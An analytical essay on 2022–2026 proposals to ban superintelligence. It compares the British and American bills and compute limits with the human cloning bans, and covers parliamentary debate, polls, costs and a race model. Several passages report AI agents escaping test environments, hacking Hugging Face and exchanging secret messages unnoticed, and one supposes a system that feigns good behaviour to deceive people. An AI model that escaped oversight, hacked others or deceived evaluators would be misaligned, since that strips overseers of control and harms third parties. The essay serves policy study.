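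The absence of cloned children is a weak counterexample to the conjecture, which sets no deadline, and fewer than thirty years have passed since Dolly. The conjecture also concerns capabilities, so on Sandberg's reading a civilisation satisfies it if it could achieve something when someone needs or wants it, even if nobody has done so yet. The bans restricted the use of human cloning, but much of the capability exists, since scientists have already cloned human embryos and brought cloned monkeys to birth.

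That makes the conjecture hard to test, since any technology still missing may arrive later. It is persuasive in practice because techniques tend to get easier and a large population will include some people who want to use them. Sandberg adds that none of the bans he reviewed was watertight. A ban on cloning can survive an occasional breach, because cloning one child would wrong that child and perhaps the mother but would not endanger everyone else.

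Even if the conjecture is true, a ban can change the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg recommends using delays to develop safer substitutes first. Something similar happened with research cloning, though nobody planned it. By the time scientists obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, they could already make similar cells by reprogramming, without using eggs.

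## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence, 2022 to 2026

Writers cited examples from biology in the debate over banning superintelligence several years before any legislator proposed a bill. In December 2022 Katja Grace of AI Impacts published an essay disputing the assumption that nobody could slow AI down. She listed technologies that people had held back from even though they seemed valuable, including human cloning and the genetic modification of humans. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, made a similar case in an essay first published in 2023. His examples include nuclear technology, space weapons, eugenics and the bioengineering of humans, a much broader category than cloning. Max Tegmark, another of the institute's founders, also made the comparison with biology in 2024.

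One good example is enough to refute the claim that people never hold back from a useful technology. But it is much weaker support for any particular law, such as those campaigners and legislators were writing by 2026.

### The House of Lords in January 2026

The comparison reached the British Parliament on 26 January 2026, when Baroness Harding, a Conservative, raised the Warnock committee during questions in the House of Lords. Three days later the Labour peer Lord Hunt repeated her point in a debate he had called on an international moratorium on superintelligence. He said that Warnock had proposed the 14-day limit on embryo research when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days, and so had thought through the moral question before the technology arrived (Hansard, 2026).

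Hunt's history was slightly wrong, because IVF already worked by the time the committee met and embryos could survive for closer to a week. The 14-day limit was also only one condition of a licensing system, so it is a precedent for regulating AI with an absolute limit, which is less than the moratorium Hunt wanted.

Hunt did not mention a closer precedent, the ban on reproductive cloning, which he had taken through the same chamber in a single day as a health minister in November 2001. Warnock probably suited his argument better, because he was trying to persuade ministers that early rules had given British embryo research a competitive advantage and could do the same for AI.

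His other examples were arms agreements: a nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he said more than 98% of countries had ratified. Baroness Foster also pointed to chemical weapons. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones recalled that a Lords committee had recommended Warnock's approach for AI eight years earlier, without success. He cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and claimed that every country had signed it within two years, though universal ratification took until 2009. These treaties all dealt with weapons or chemicals that people were already making, so none was a pre-emptive ban. In one respect they are better precedents than cloning, because governments and companies gave up things they valued.

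Other peers thought a moratorium would fail. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, had discussed the idea with colleagues at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, and concluded that it "would be unenforceable". He did not explain why. He preferred Harding's proposal for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, and wanted the government to consider forcing companies to open their models to the institute's testers. Lord Markham expected superintelligence to be easier to hide than nuclear weapons, which North Korea had obtained even though building them takes enriched uranium and large facilities that other countries can observe. Baroness Neville-Jones would have welcomed a moratorium but saw no prospect of one while Donald Trump was president.

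Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, did not take up the idea. She said existing regulators would deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and declined to speculate about new legislation. She also wanted Britain to stay competitive, because "it matters who influences and builds the models".

Regulating AI at the point of use is almost the opposite of how the cloning laws work. Those laws forbid making or implanting the embryo, because once a cloned child exists it is too late to prevent the cloning. Clement-Jones thought regulation would also come too late once superintelligence existed, since a regulator could not control how people used something more intelligent than the regulator.

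### The British bill

ControlAI, a non-profit group that campaigns against superintelligence, supported Hunt's debate and then drafted a bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. Hunt had asked for a moratorium, but the bill would impose a permanent prohibition.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, in its draft of May 2026, defines superintelligence as any AI system that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence. The bill as introduced has nearly the same definition, judging by the passage the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes.

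The draft also restricts precursors, meaning capabilities or resources that it treats as steps towards superintelligence. It divides them into three kinds.

- **Resources** are measurable inputs, and ministers would have to include computing power. Major suppliers would keep a register of their customers and report how they share out their capacity. Any supplier who suspected that a customer was breaking the law would have to tell the Home Secretary.
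- **Skills** are hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. They count only if the AI can exercise them with no meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering the data they use for training, and could be fined for failing to do so.
- **Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names one, automated AI research.

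Developing a superintelligence intentionally or recklessly would be a crime, as would deploying or operating one. Deliberately improving a precursor skill would count as helping to develop a superintelligence. The maximum sentence for all these offences, and for pursuing automated AI research, would be life in prison, compared with ten years under Britain's cloning law. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would have to order the model, its training data and the hardware destroyed.

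The draft has no exemption for research. A defendant could not argue that the work was meant to be beneficial, followed a voluntary industry code or was a by-product of other research. The draft would give whistleblowers immunity and set up a scheme so that fear of prosecution does not deter people from reporting accidents.

The Home Secretary would enforce the law or delegate the job to another public body. Inspectors could enter a company's premises and test its systems, and could forbid the company to watch or record the tests, presumably to prevent developers from training a model to pass. If a system's skills came close to threatening national security, the Home Secretary could order its developer to stop for up to six months at a time, even if nobody had broken the law. The prohibitions would also bind the Crown, so they would apply to a secret government project.

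Work done entirely abroad would not be an offence, but the law would apply if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in Britain. It would therefore cover a company whose London staff trained a model in an American data centre. The government would have to seek an international ban, hold a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months, and plan for the possibility that somebody builds superintelligence abroad.

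### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they released with the announcement, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and AI that meets either one would count. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

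The sponsors seem to have raised the capability threshold before introducing the bill. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the first definition as a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report, also describes a system that exceeds human ability. The change matters because a system that only matches people across a broad range of tasks is much closer to those already on sale.

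The bill also bans systems with certain precursor characteristics. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, reports that the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of the six, and a company could not keep one for internal use.

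A separate pause would cover all systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. It would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it.

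An individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to twenty years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a technology news site, explains as forced dissolution and the loss of its charter. The department would monitor advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department towards an international ban, and the United States would use export controls to hold back development elsewhere.

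### The bills beside the cloning laws

The table compares the two bills with three of the cloning laws as their legislatures first passed them.

| Law or bill | Act forbidden | Who could see it happen | Nearby research that stays lawful | Does the ban expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1997 | Nuclear transfer to start a pregnancy | Clinic staff and the patient | Research cloning | Yes, after five years |
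| Britain, 2001 | Placing in a woman an embryo not created by fertilisation | Clinic staff, the patient and licensing inspectors | Research cloning under licence | No |
| Australia, 2002 | Creating, placing, importing or exporting a cloned embryo | Laboratory and clinic staff | Cloning animals | No, but a review was due within three years |
| British superintelligence bill | Developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence; automated AI research | Developers, government inspectors and, in part, suppliers of computing power | AI work that does not improve the listed skills | No |
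| American superintelligence bill | Developing or deploying a superintelligence; developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a precursor trait | Developers and the new department | Work on systems with none of the traits and, during the pause, below 10^25 operations | The ban does not; the pause ends once the department has staff and rules |

The cloning laws forbid an act that anyone present can see, such as placing an embryo in a womb, while the AI bills mostly forbid making something with a particular ability. A supplier can see that a customer is using thousands of chips, but not whether the resulting model can hack into a bank. The developer may not know either until it tests the finished model. This explains why both bills rely so much on government testing, which no cloning law needed.

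It also makes accidental offences more likely. A company could train a better programming assistant and discover afterwards that the model was also better at hacking, whereas a doctor can't implant a cloned embryo by accident during ordinary IVF. The British draft provides for this with a scheme for reporting accidents. But it also presumes that a developer's work posed a substantial risk if the work materially improved a precursor skill, which would help a prosecutor prove recklessness. According to Schlangen, the American bill also punishes reckless violations.

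Both bills resemble the full bans on cloning more than the partial ones in what they leave lawful. Their precursor clauses extend the ban to earlier steps, as the full cloning bans did by covering research cloning. But most supporters of full cloning bans thought that making and destroying a human embryo was wrong in itself, while Sanders and Casar object to precursors mainly because of the harm they could cause or lead to.

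Neither superintelligence ban has an expiry date, although the sponsors' main argument is that nobody can control such systems at present. The US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which also based its case on the state of the technology, wanted its cloning ban to lapse unless Congress renewed it. The statement against superintelligence that Foster cited in the Lords, which has about 800 prominent signatories, is closer to the commission's view because its proposed prohibition would last until there is scientific and public consensus.

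Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objects to the American bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) because the ban would be permanent and the United States would adopt it alone. He wants a federal AI agency and could accept a pause of several years.

The commission's sunset clause would have made cloning legal again if Congress deadlocked. The American pause on AI has the opposite weakness, because it would continue indefinitely if Congress or the president failed to staff the new department, even if the systems had become safe.

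### Testing the definitions

The same system could be a superintelligence under one bill but not the other. A system that surpasses every human scientist but can only answer questions, and has no means of resisting the authorities, would meet the first American definition but possibly not the British one. A system that is good only at breaking into computers, but can disable the networks that the police and intelligence services depend on, would probably be a superintelligence under the British bill. It would not meet the first American definition, and would meet the second only if it could go on to disempower humanity, but its hacking ability would still make it illegal as a precursor under the American bill.

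The British approach avoids having to measure intelligence, but a court would have to judge what a system could do to an army or a government. Testers can measure some of the skills involved, but nobody can run the full experiment. The American definition is easier to test one task at a time, but it is hard to choose the people and tasks for the comparison. Tarassenko told the Lords about a Google DeepMind scale that runs from the level of an unskilled person to a system that outperforms all humans. "Exceeds human cognitive ability" could refer to several points on that scale. Because AI is much better at some tasks than others, the verdict would also depend on how many domains a court counted and how finely it divided them.

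Germany's argument over mitochondrial genes was a milder version of this problem, because a laboratory could at least measure how much a clone's genes differed from its donor's.

Schlangen's main objection to the precursor clauses is that AI companies already have systems with the listed traits, and that the sponsors acknowledged this when they introduced the bill. They said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and can automate research to build smarter AI, both of which are on the list. A law against possessing any system with one of these traits would therefore outlaw products that millions of people use.

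This seems right as a reading of the text Schlangen quotes, and the trait of deceiving humans strengthens the point, since any chatbot that can write a convincing scam email or bluff at cards has some capacity to deceive. The British draft defines manipulation more narrowly, counting it only when the AI can act independently and the result would be serious harm or a threat to public safety. Its clause on acquiring money is looser. An AI agent that ran a profitable online shop by itself might have that skill, and a company that deliberately made the agent better at business could, on a literal reading, be committing a crime that carries a life sentence.

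The sponsors reply that present systems are part of the problem. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. In one case, which became known in July 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The press release adds that people have recently used AI to create new viruses. It also quotes earlier promises by the three companies to stop or pause development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to keep them.

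These incidents make a reasonable case for restricting precursors. A ban that applied only once a system could overpower a government would come too late to enforce. Legislators could safely ban only the last step of cloning, implantation, because a cloned embryo stays in the dish unless a doctor chooses to implant it.

But the sponsors' reasoning does not settle how to treat systems that people already use. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests they expect most products to remain available in a safer form. Removal may work for knowledge of how to make a virus. It is less likely to work for hacking, because repairing a security flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first, so a model that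 lost the ability to find flaws would also be worse at programming.

The main ban in each bill is pre-emptive, but the ban on precursors mostly isn't. None of the cloning laws made clinics stop a treatment that patients were already receiving.

### Drawing the line at computing power

Legislators could avoid some of these difficulties by limiting how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft international agreement that takes this approach. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would be legal under monitoring, and smaller runs would be largely unrestricted. The limit for further training of an existing model would be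 lower, at 10^23 operations. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, a common type of AI chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training uses perhaps 40% of that, so an unmonitored cluster of sixteen would perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, it would need about five years to reach the 10^24 limit, but only eighteen days to reach the monitored threshold of 10^22. The rule on clusters would therefore make it slow to break the main ban in secret, though a small group could easily evade the lower threshold.

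A computing limit is easier to apply and enforce than the definitions in the two bills. A developer can work out before starting a run whether it would be legal, and inspectors can check compliance by tracking chips, without judging how intelligent the resulting system is. A computing limit is also the AI proposal most like Warnock's 14-day rule, since both replace a disputed judgement with a number.

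The resemblance is incomplete because Warnock's limit matched a visible change in the embryo, while no known change happens in an AI system at 10^24 or 10^25 operations. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the American pause would cover models of that size. The draft agreement's limit is a tenth of the American one. Both were set well below the 2026 frontier as a precaution.

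A fixed limit on computing power also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that each year developers need only a third of the computing power they needed the year before to get the same ability. After two years, a legal run just under 10^24 operations would produce what had once taken 9 × 10^24. To deal with this, the draft would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would allow the limits to change. The ban on research brings back the problem of definition, because somebody would have to decide which papers and experiments it covers.

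### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

None of these proposals has become law, and no government has adopted the draft agreement. Sobel's is a private member's bill. According to Pinsent Masons, such bills very rarely become law without government support and time in Parliament. The UK government has refused to pursue a ban and has kept its policy of regulating AI mainly at the point of use.

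The Sanders and Casar bill has some unusual supporters, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Congress controlled by Republicans, who have struggled to agree on far milder rules. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump again told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

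American legislators have begun to propose narrower bans. In late September Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a wider bill to regulate the industry that includes a temporary ban on "recursive AI", according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). The term refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. In November Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the new Congress and might even attract Republicans.

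A narrower bill would avoid the disputes over weapons, deception and hacking, much as France and Germany tried to separate reproductive cloning from research cloning at the United Nations. But it would not be pre-emptive. Reason cites a November estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving at certain tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

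Casar would also need to define "recursive self-improvement". When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the phrase once without defining it. ControlAI's draft is more precise. It bans attempts to have AI carry out a substantial part of AI research when the AI influences the goals or methods and no person has approved them before each material stage. A company could therefore let AI do nearly all the work as long as a person approved the goals and methods before each of those stages. The draft's definition of the dangerous skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the draft has no such rule for automated research, so a researcher who approved hundreds of an AI's proposals without reading them might keep the whole project legal.

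## Whether those conditions hold for superintelligence

The cloning laws show that governments sometimes prohibit a technology before anyone has built it. They are weaker evidence that such a prohibition works. Cloning a person was hard and few people wanted to do it, so there might be no cloned child today even if no country had passed a law.

The bans on reproductive cloning also provide little evidence about whether governments can stop a technology that many people want, because few people wanted reproductive cloning. Full bans, which also covered research cloning, are better evidence that governments can do this, because many scientists wanted research cloning. However, Australia later gave up its full ban.

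The cloning bans are therefore a useful precedent for superintelligence only to the extent that the conditions behind them also hold for AI. The comparison with research cloning, IVF and germline editing suggested that the two most important conditions were that few people stood to lose from a ban and that nearly everyone agreed nobody should clone a child.

### Barnett's objections and the replies he received

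In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that keeping AI development paused for many decades would probably require a world government and intrusive surveillance. Greg Colbourn, who wanted an indefinite global pause, replied that a strong taboo would be enough once people accepted that AI could kill everyone. He used human cloning as an example, asking how many human clones had been born even though the world is not a police state.

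Barnett agreed that a taboo might hold for decades but thought it unlikely, for six reasons:

1. Several well-funded companies were already trying hard to build human-level AI. As far as he knew, that had never been true of human cloning.
2. Cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, while training a human-level AI might eventually cost about $1 million. One rich person would need to do it only once, because anyone can copy the finished software.
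3. The payoff from AI that worked as intended would probably be much greater than the payoff from cloning, and would come much sooner.
4. The same chips run video games and other things that nobody objects to, so a taboo would have to cover those as well.
5. AI is just software, and few people feel disgust at a program like GPT-4.
6. The world would probably never agree completely that AI was too dangerous to build. The arguments were speculative, and a dangerous system might behave well at first in order to deceive people.

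Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that open-ended legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He cited the moratoriums on human cloning as examples of a halt becoming an indefinite ban. But he saw the same outcome for AI as a danger, because AI might cure diseases and make people many times richer.

Colbourn answered Barnett's point about companies with the example of eugenics, which had respectable support until the Nazis discredited it. Powerful people can evidently turn against a practice, but they turned against eugenics after it had done enormous harm, so it is a poor model for a ban in advance. Barnett's point is also stronger than it was in 2023, because the companies now invest far more.

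His prediction about cheap training has not come true yet. He estimated $1 million for 10^24 computing operations, which is plausible, since an H100 chip running at 40% of its capacity would need about 700,000 hours, or $1.4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. But GPT-4 took roughly twenty times as many operations, by outside estimates, and it was well short of human-level ability at many tasks. Developers have since relied on ever larger data centres, which for now makes a ban easier to enforce.

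This may not last. Barnett cited an estimate that, in computer vision, the computing power needed for a given result halved about every nine months. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in five years. Colbourn expected governments to have halted the development of better chips by then, but that would be a second ban, on another large industry.

On shared hardware, Colbourn replied that governments would need to restrict only huge concentrations of chips, at least initially. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social impact at Stanford, disputes this in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, July 2026). He points out that a large data centre might be mining bitcoin, streaming films or processing shopping orders. This is a good argument against relying on satellite pictures, which show only that a building exists, but a weaker one against sending inspectors inside.

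Colbourn thought disgust might come once AI-controlled robots could do people's jobs, perhaps within a year or two. Three years later, most Americans do not seem to find AI repugnant. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and only 39.7% agreed that using AI in science would let people control nature in ways they shouldn't. In a Gallup poll the same year, 86% said cloning humans was morally wrong.

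Public hostility has instead grown towards data centres. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026 found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Local opposition could slow construction, but people worried about energy costs may be satisfied if a company builds elsewhere or pays for its own power.

Colbourn conceded the last objection, calling the lack of agreement "a massive problem". He compared the situation to asking for a global lockdown in December 2019, before people had started dying of Covid. Something like a warning came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that a scientific panel backed by the United Nations then warned that current safeguards were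 "unravelling". Kaplan drew the opposite lesson. He wrote that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards and asked for an attack, and that the system finished its task and reported the results instead of pursuing goals of its own. Since people drew opposite lessons even from an actual escape, Barnett was probably right to expect the disagreement to persist.

### What a ban would cost, and whom

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720 billion to $740 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion of that between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the year's total is nearly three times that of 2024 and that investors are waiting for returns. A hypothetical business selling a thousand human clones a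 year might take in $200 million. The four companies invest that much about every two and a half hours.

The effect on the wider economy is smaller than these sums suggest. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what the boom had added by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2½% of GDP, but it has raised GDP by only about 0.3% because most of the equipment is imported. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices brings the figure to about 0.6%.

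Furman also simulated the end of the boom. If the building stopped and the gains in AI shares vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, a much smaller drop than in a recession. This estimate comes from one model, which leaves out any productivity gains from AI. Furman thinks those gains are only starting to appear. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also finds small effects on productivity so far.

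On these figures, the United States could afford to stop. But the losses would fall heavily on a small group with strong reasons to oppose a ban. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Lenders also have a growing stake. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that data centres could need investment worth 3.6% of GDP every year until 2032, with a growing share of it borrowed.

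Cloning also had no existing customers. In an autumn 2025 poll, 46% of American adults said they used AI tools at least weekly. Carollo and colleagues report that adoption is growing quickly among both consumers and firms, though most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Supporters of a ban reply that these stakes are an illusion. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that nobody can use the power of a superintelligence that kills everyone. If that is right, a company that expects to profit from building one is mistaken.

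This argument works on someone already convinced that superintelligence would be fatal, but less well on a company that sees, say, a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of enormous profit. Such a company might want to stop if stopping made it safe. But if a competitor then built the same system, the company would face the same catastrophe with no chance of the profit. Companies also make money from systems short of superintelligence. Each new model can be worth selling until somebody builds the fatal one, and nobody knows in advance which one that will be.

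Another reply is that people could keep most of the benefits without superintelligence. The supplement would not restrict today's chatbots or self-driving cars, and it would exempt medical AI that had oversight and did not become dangerously general. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, likewise says that controllable tools can cure diseases and drive scientific discovery. Kaplan's examples also support this reply, though he opposes a ban. His main example of a benefit is self-driving cars, which he thinks could reduce the toll of road accidents by 80% to 90%, and most of his others come from research that current systems already assist.

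The claim is harder to defend for benefits that depend on general ability. In a debate on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Superintelligence*, Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, imagined a system that had solved most outstanding problems in mathematics, made a century of scientific progress in five or ten years, and was a better lawyer and programmer than anyone alive. He expected something like it by about 2030, thought it would not pose the dangers that worry supporters of a ban, and feared that a legal definition of superintelligence would cover it.

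Narrower AI systems could make a ban on superintelligence more acceptable to the public, much as reprogrammed cells gave scientists a substitute for research cloning, though nobody knows what share of AI's benefits these systems would provide. They would be less likely to satisfy investors, who have paid for data centres because they expect AI to keep getting better at a wide range of work.

### Agreement that nobody should build it

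The Future of Life Institute released the Superintelligence Statement in October 2025, and Baroness Foster cited it in the House of Lords. It calls for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

Like opponents of cloning, the signatories had varied reasons. Max Tegmark, who represented the institute in the debate with Ball, said Mike Mullen, a former head of the US military, saw losing control of superintelligence as a threat to national security. Other signatories feared that workers would come to depend on handouts from the government or a few companies. Religious leaders thought superintelligence would damage human dignity.

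Polls also find wide support for holding back on superintelligence, though the answers depend on the alternatives offered. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey the institute commissioned of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", that supporters promise enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The table gives the main results from both.

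| Poll | What people were choosing or judging | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | How superhuman AI should be developed | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 30% said never |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can demonstrate control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
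| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | The same ban, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |

The 82% is probably an overestimate of firm opinion, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they aren't offered an alternative. When voters could choose between a ban and mandatory standards, only 21% chose the ban, even though it would end once research had proved the systems safe.

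Tegmark has claimed that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The figure seems to come from the Future of Life Institute's own survey, summarised in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), in which only 5% wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". But the other 95% include people who were undecided or were content to let companies develop it in the normal way. The 64% is a better measure of opposition, and 30% of all respondents opposed superhuman AI permanently. In Gallup's 2003 poll, 86% wanted to outlaw cloning intended to produce a birth.

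The polls give more reason to expect that AI legislation could avoid the kind of deadlock that stopped Congress from banning cloning. Senators who disagreed about research cloning often preferred no law to the other side's ban. For AI, voters seem to rank mandatory standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. If legislators had the same preferences, they could pass a law, though it would more likely set standards than impose a ban. However, companies that would lose money may prefer no law to either, and they have more influence over legislators than the average voter does.

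Cloning had few respectable defenders, but a ban on superintelligence has serious opponents who accept that AI is dangerous. Ball argues that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a ban would need an exception for some approved group. That group would have a monopoly, perhaps a global one, on the most powerful technology in the world, and he worries that this could lead to tyranny. Kaplan, writing in *Persuasion*, thinks intelligence is too varied to measure, so no test could separate a superintelligence from an ordinary AI system.

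Tegmark replied to Ball that the law would not need to define superintelligence. A company would have to convince independent experts that its system would not, for example, overthrow the government, much as a drug company has to run clinical trials. Ball said this was a licensing system, not a ban, and Tegmark agreed. In practice, licensing could have the same effect as a ban as long as no company could prove that it could control its system. Kaplan also wants independent experts to test and approve the more powerful systems. The two sides are closer on procedure than on the size of the danger. Tegmark put the chance of losing control without regulation above 90%. Ball said 0.01%, though he later said he had made the number up on the spot because he did not take the exercise seriously.

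### The United States, China and the incentive to race

Rivalry between states hardly affected cloning. Germany lost no security when Britain licensed research cloning, so each country could make its own law. A government acting on its own to ban superintelligence would have to consider what would happen if a rival built it.

President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that the American government opposed international control of AI. Other governments were more willing, according to Aguirre. On 21 September, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell speech on 22 September. The next day, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models, which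 is much less than a ban.

The evidence about China is mixed. In September 2025 the head of Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. But the head of Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, signed the Superintelligence Statement, according to the host of the Cognitive Revolution. Tegmark thinks the Communist Party would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. He cites Elon Musk's account of telling senior officials in 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would end up running the country, and says new AI regulations followed within a month or so. The story is second-hand, and the officials may already have been preparing the rules, but fear of losing power is a believable motive.

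Many Americans believe China is ahead in AI. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 31% of men and 41% of women said China was more advanced, while 18% of men and 7% of women said the United States was. People who believe their country is behind may be less willing to stop developing AI, even if they dislike where it leads.

Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the Superintelligence Statement, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. But a government may think control is likely enough to justify the risk, or may fear a rival's victory more than an accident. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) presents a mathematical model of when stopping would serve a state's own interest. Two of the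 paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute.

### A model of when to stop

Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −C. C can be greater than 1 because the harm from human extinction could be much larger than the benefit of winning.

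A winner that paused keeps control for certain. A winner that raced keeps control with a probability of 0.85, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C],

where s is its own probability of keeping control if it wins and r is its rival's.

Racing also improves a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on the states' relative strength and on how uncertain the route to superintelligence is. In one example, two states are evenly matched, the winner's advantage is 1, and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale). Each state has a 50% chance of winning if both make the same choice, but a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time. The table shows one state's expected payoffs for three values of C.

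| Choices | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

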